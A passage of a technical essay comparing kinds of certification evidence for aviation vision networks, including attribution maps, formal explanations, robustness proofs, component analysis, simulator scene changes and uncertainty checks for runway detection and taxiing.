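McDermid and colleagues at the University of York link families of explanation methods to the people who need an explanation and their reasons for wanting one. They also insist on connecting these methods to explanations of the human decisions made during development. If an investigator wants to know why a network misplaced the runway in one frame, a local attribution at least addresses the question, because it concerns a single output. A heat map can't tell a certifier why the developer considered 40 airports enough, so that answer has to come from the developer.

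Engineers who use attribution for debugging need much less from it. A debugging method can be wrong most of the time and still save work if engineers test every suspicion directly. If one suspicion in five is correct and each test takes a day, finding a fault takes five days on average, a small effort compared with the consequences of discovering it in flight. Cima and colleagues recommend this use when they propose studying failures in more depth than an error rate allows. The evidence from human readers also fits this use, since maps helped them most when they were looking for bugs and biases.

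Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that developers should use models people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Cima and colleagues reproduce one of her examples, in which the saliency maps for "husky" and "flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost alike, so neither map explains its label.

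CoDANN II leaves interpretable models aside because it assumes that simpler models could not reach the required performance. This assumption is plausible for finding a runway in a camera image, but developers can still keep the opaque part of the system small. Daedalean's landing system uses a network to estimate six geometric quantities and ordinary software to calculate the position from them, so reviewers can check the position calculation line by line.

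The assumption is much weaker for ACAS Xu, because an engineer can look up any entry in the table that its networks imitate. An applicant who prefers the network has to justify giving up that ability to get a smaller file.

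## Other evidence for the same certification questions

An applicant can support EASA's three goals with evidence other than attribution maps. Some alternatives prove a statement about the network, and others measure its behaviour directly, so nobody has to interpret a picture. But the proofs work only for networks much smaller than the ones used to detect runways.

### Sets of pixels that provably fix the output

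A formal explanation is a set of pixels that guarantees the network's output, much like the minimal sets of features that Marques-Silva and Huang use to define relevance. Here, though, the other pixels may vary only within a stated bound, and the output may move by up to a stated tolerance. For an image x, a set of pixels A, a bound ε and a tolerance δ, the condition is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every image x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε in every other pixel

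*VeriX* finds such a set by starting with all pixels fixed and visiting them one at a time. At each pixel, a verifier (a program that proves or refutes statements about all inputs in a range) checks whether the output stays within tolerance when this pixel varies along with those already freed. If it does, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the pixel joins the explanation, and the verifier supplies an altered image whose output falls outside the tolerance.

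Occlusion gives a share of zero to both of two interchangeable edge lines because it tests each line separately. The formal procedure avoids this fault by testing pixels jointly. It releases the first line, cannot release the second as well, and so keeps the second. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a study by Airbus and university researchers, states the general rule that two features can be irrelevant individually but critical together.

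The result still depends on the settings. The table shows the procedure applied to the earlier detector with the score 0.5R + 0.3RL + 0.1T, starting with all three regions fully visible.

| How far visibility may fall | Tolerance δ | Order | Regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 0 | 0.2 | Any | Runway surface, lights |
| To 0.6 | 0.2 | Any | Runway surface |
| To 0 | 0.35 | Terrain before lights | Runway surface, lights |
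| To 0 | 0.35 | Lights before terrain | Runway surface, terrain |

All four statements are true, but an applicant who wanted to leave the approach lights out of the explanation could choose the second or fourth row. *VeriX* visits the least sensitive pixels first, which here would be the terrain, so it would keep the lights, as in the third row. An authority with a question about the lights can avoid the issue of order by asking for a single check in which only the lights vary, from fully on to off.

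### Proofs for the taxiing network

*VeriX* applied the procedure to a small network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLUs, and its average error on test images is 0.824 metres. With ε at 5 per cent of the brightness range, the explanations mostly cover the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. In some images they also include bare pavement at the bottom centre, because the network's estimate also depends on where the centreline is absent.

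Here the verifier has shown that changing any one of these pavement pixels, along with the released ones, can push the estimate out of tolerance. This supports the input-output link more firmly than a saliency map does, since a reviewer might dismiss bright pavement in the map as noise.

*VeriX* overstates its guarantee, though, when it suggests that the estimate would remain acceptable under modest brightness changes due to weather. The guarantee holds only if the pixels in the explanation are unchanged, and weather changes those too. The condition also compares the network's estimate with its original estimate, so, like attribution, it cannot reveal a constant error in the position.

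The run times are for three other versions of the taxiing network, with ε at 3 per cent:

| Taxiing network | Average time per check | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs | 0.020 s | 115 s |
| Larger fully connected network | 0.085 s | 387 s |
| Convolutional network | 2.609 s | 8,815 s, or almost two and a half hours |

*VeriX* gives no explanation sizes for the taxiing images. Its explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels for handwritten digits and 357 of 1,024 for traffic signs. Anchors, a heuristic method that also returns a set of supposedly sufficient regions, produced larger sets without a guarantee. When the researchers overlaid 1,000 other images on the pixels outside the Anchors sets, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations still held. *VeriX* guarantees its own explanations against much smaller changes, of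 5 and 0.5 per cent.

### Why formal explanations do not yet reach landing networks

Minimal explanations are slow to compute for two reasons. Each check on a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, so its running time can grow exponentially with network size, and each explanation needs about one check per pixel. At 2.6 seconds per check, a frame of 224 by 224 pixels would take 36 hours for a single coordinate, and each check on a full landing network would take far longer.

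In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of checks by testing pixels in batches and splitting a batch only when it failed. They also found a better order for visiting the pixels. For a convolutional traffic-sign network, the average explanation shrank from 569 to 356 pixels and the time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds. Their main experiments do not include the taxiing network.

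They also found that explanations tend to be larger when the network is wrong. In a simple digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for incorrect ones. Computing explanations is too slow for use in flight, but a developer could use their size to choose which frames to examine first.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, instead reduce the computation each check needs. They merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output ranges are guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. Any set of pixels sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the set is too large to be useful, they restore some neurons and try again.

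Boumazouza and colleagues replace exact checks with linear bounds on how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead. If the lead is 1.0 and three pixels could reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the method can let any two of them vary together, but not all three. The method produced formal explanations for a ResNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where exact methods are intractable. When the bounds are too loose, the calculated lead is zero or less before any pixel varies, so the method cannot let any pixel vary.

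Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish sound verifiers, whose proofs always hold, from complete ones, which always reach an answer. Methods based on bounds are sound but incomplete. With such a verifier, *VeriX* took 8,770 seconds per explanation on a network of 106,416 ReLUs, but the explanations include every pixel that the verifier could not resolve. If the approach lights are outside the explanation, the network provably does not need them within the stated bound, but if they are inside, the verifier may simply have failed to prove this. Exact Shapley values can instead prove that the network uses an input, because an input with a non-zero share must affect the output, but a share of zero does not prove that the input is unused.

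### Robustness proofs for an Airbus object classifier

A verifier can also test a network's behaviour without producing an explanation. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) does this for an Airbus prototype that labels an object on the ground as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs, takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

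For each correctly classified image, the researchers tried to prove that the class stays the same under every brightness, contrast or noise change up to a given size. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, a contrast change stretches or compresses the pixels' differences from a mean value, and noise changes each pixel independently. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The brightness and noise results cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

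| Change | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 50 per cent | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 90 per cent | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness shifts. This is partly true by definition, since a brightness shift of 0.1 is one of the changes that noise of 0.1 allows. Noise also includes patterns of 1,024 separate adjustments that no camera is likely to produce. The undecided cases are queries that timed out after six and a quarter hours, so they don't show that the classifier failed. Proofs took a little over a minute on average for brightness and about half an hour for noise of 0.1.

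Each proof covers infinitely many images, which no collection of saliency maps can do, and so contributes to the third goal, the absence of unintended behaviours. But the images all lie close to one test photograph, so a proof for a photograph of a van doesn't cover the same van from another angle.

The image changes in this study don't address spurious cues, but the method could. To model brightness, the researchers added an input to the network that feeds the same number into every pixel. An engineer could connect this input only to the pixels that show the approach lights and try to prove that a reported corner stays within two pixels as the lights go from on to off. Only one number varies, as with brightness, so the proof should take much less computation than one for noise. The obstacle is again the size of a landing network.

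### Components inside a landing network

Valentin and colleagues examine the intermediate activations of a landing network. They interpret EASA's guidance as requiring evidence about a system's internal "situation representation". They argue that a network should at least separate the runway's structure from the image's style, and that its outputs should then depend mainly on structure.

They built the network to make this analysis possible. A vision transformer divides a 224-by-224-pixel crop into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The output head, the last part of the network, has only about 1,500 parameters. For each runway corner, it gives every patch a score, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and returns the weighted average of the patch positions. Because the head is so small, the transformer has to do most of the processing when it produces the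 patch descriptions. With a pretrained transformer, the median error on test images was 1.91 pixels.

The researchers then looked for 512 recurring components from which they could rebuild each patch description, using at most eight at a time. The result reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation. Their images came from four sources: the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. For each component, they measured how often it was active in each source and calculated

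variation = standard deviation of the four rates / mean of the four rates

They called the half of the components with the lowest variation "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". In a somewhat curated selection, the contentful components responded to threshold markings, runway edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic ones to textures and rendering artefacts.

The head's reliance on each component was measured by multiplying the strength of the connection between them by the component's average activation. Contentful components accounted for 81.7 per cent of the total, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over five training runs. Unlike a saliency map, this figure describes the network across all 47,472 test images.

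The contentful share is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't separate a better landing network from a worse one. The same network trained from scratch had a median error of 3.19 pixels, far worse than the pretrained one's, but its contentful share of 79.8 per cent was statistically the same.

The split also puts half of the components in each group whatever the network has learned, and the reliance measure favours the stable half. For example, suppose two components have equally strong connections to the head and are equally strong when active, but one is active in 10 per cent of patches in all four sources and the other in 10 per cent of patches in only one source. If the sources are equally large, the first has four times the average activation and gets 80 per cent of the reliance. Real components need not follow this pattern, but a share near 80 per cent can arise even if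 the head has no preference for structure.

The measure also does not show which components move the corners. A component that is equally active in every patch, as one for uniform haze might be, adds the same amount to every patch's score. The softmax cancels this addition, so the component cannot move a corner, but the measure still counts it in full. Switching components off one at a time and measuring the corners would show which ones move them, but Valentin and colleagues leave this test to future work.

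The most serious gap is residual bias shared by all four sources. A component that responds to approach lights in all four would count as contentful, and heavy reliance on it would improve the result. The researchers acknowledge the general problem, noting that clear skies would also count as content if all four sources had them.

They also propose an in-flight monitor that checks whether enough of the expected components are active to trust the network's answer. It adds up positive weights for the active components and converts the sum into a probability. In one setting it needed only 34 of the 512 components, 78 per cent of them contentful. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, so a random image with a runway scored higher than a random image without one in 96 per cent of comparisons.

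The researchers made the images without a runway by cropping landing frames so that all four runway corners lay outside the picture. This makes the contrast with the runway images artificial and fairly easy to detect. The experiment does not test cases that a monitor in service would have to handle, such as a runway half hidden by fog or a road that resembles a runway.

### Changing the scene across a whole test set

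The simulator test with the approach lights switched off gives much stronger evidence when an engineer runs it on a whole test set. If no reported corner moves by more than two pixels in 1,000 independently chosen approaches, the authority can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that switching the lights off would move a corner that far in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such approaches. A computer counts the shifts, so a reviewer doesn't have to spot them, but the result still depends on how well the simulator represents real approaches.

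To test the effect of the background, the engineer could render each of 100 views of a runway in ten landscapes, without moving the camera between them. The true corner positions are then identical in all ten frames, so any spread in the reported positions comes from the landscape. With photographs, the engineer can check whether retouching itself affects the result by pasting the runway back into its own background and confirming that the reported corner positions do not change.

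The engineer also has to state in advance how each change should affect the network's output. Switching off the lights should not move the predicted corners, but painting over the threshold may well make a sound network less accurate, because the threshold helps define two of the corners. As in the taxiing test with the repainted centreline, moving the whole runway ten pixels to the left should move every predicted corner by the same amount.

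Tests that change one cue at a time can miss harmful combinations. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes an automatic search for such combinations in Boeing's experimental taxiing system. The researchers defined a range of runway scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and ran them in the X-Plane flight simulator. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers then used the same tools to debug the system and retrain its neural network.

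A search for failures across scenarios tests the aircraft's path as well as the network's individual outputs, so it can expose errors that build on each other. But because the search deliberately looks for failures, the number it finds is weak evidence of how often the system would fail in service. It also cannot vary a condition that nobody included in the scenarios.

### Uncertainty estimates and error bounds for landing

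A landing network can also estimate the uncertainty of each answer. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to return a standard deviation with every corner coordinate. The training penalises both errors that are large relative to the estimated uncertainty and needlessly large uncertainties. The best network had an average error of 0.5 pixels on validation images.

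Such estimates are useful only if they are calibrated. For example, about 68 per cent of the true positions should lie within one standard deviation of the reported ones. The researchers checked the smallest of their three networks, found it slightly overconfident, and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Calibration on familiar images doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and they warn that the network can be confident and badly wrong on those.

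They therefore added a check adapted from satellite navigation. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four reported corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares the two sets in units of the predicted uncertainty. The corners supply eight numbers and the fit uses six, which leaves two to reveal a contradiction. If the errors are as the network predicts, the chance that the resulting statistic exceeds a threshold t is

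exp(−t/2)

A threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames per second, that would be about eight false alarms in a 79-second approach, so a practical system would need a higher threshold or a rule that combines frames.

When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the check clearly separated the faulty answers from the normal ones. They point out that it fails when the corner errors are consistent. If all four corners are five pixels too far right, they fit an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction. The check would also accept the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because they fit a possible aircraft position. The check runs in flight and needs no explanation of the network, so it suits EASA's monitoring objectives better than EASA's search for residual bias.

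Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, prove a bound on the error relative to the aircraft's true position. They divide all possible aircraft states into small cells and use the geometry of the camera to calculate which pixels a runway could occupy from each cell. A filter finds the cell that matches the image. If a learned network's estimate lies in that cell, the system accepts it; otherwise, it uses the cell's centre. This check would catch a constant offset in the network's estimates larger than the cell, which neither attribution nor a formal explanation can do.

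The proof assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and that no clutter overlaps the area around the runway. A parallel runway violates the first assumption and could violate the second. The method also works with black-and-white images from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. It describes the runway by its two side lines.

### Costs and limits side by side

The table compares these kinds of evidence with attribution. The network sizes are the largest in the studies described here.

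| Evidence | Claim it supports | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Each region's share in one output | None about how the output responds to a change | From one backward pass to thousands of runs per image | Large convolutional networks and transformers |
| Formal explanation | Certain pixels fix one output within a tolerance | Proof, close to one image | Two minutes to two and a half hours per taxiing image | Exact: small convolutional network, 27 × 54 pixels. With bounds: 106,416 ReLUs, or a ResNet on CIFAR-10 |
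| Robustness proof | The class survives noise, brightness or contrast changes | Proof, close to one image | About a minute to half an hour per typical proof, with many noise queries undecided | About 8,000 ReLUs, 32 × 32 pixels |
| Component analysis | The output head relies mainly on components common to all image sources | None | One analysis of the whole test set, on a network designed for it | Vision transformer, 224 × 224 pixels |
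| Scene changes | A named cue moves the output by less than a limit | Statistical, for the kind of images tested | Two runs per frame, plus rendering or editing | Any network that an engineer can run |
| Uncertainty with geometric check | Errors have the predicted size and the corners fit the runway | Statistical, while flight resembles the validation data | 30 to 60 frames per second on a laptop | EfficientNet-B5, 224 × 224 pixels |
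| Filter with error bound | The position error stays below a limit | Proof, under two assumptions about the scene | One set of filters for every cell of aircraft states | No limit on the learned estimator, which the proof does not cover |

For the unlit airfield, the obvious first choice is to render the approaches with the lights off, since this works on a full-sized landing network and gives a result in pixels. The proofs are more practical for small networks such as those for ACAS Xu, which have five inputs and would need at most a handful of checks per explanation instead of 50,176.
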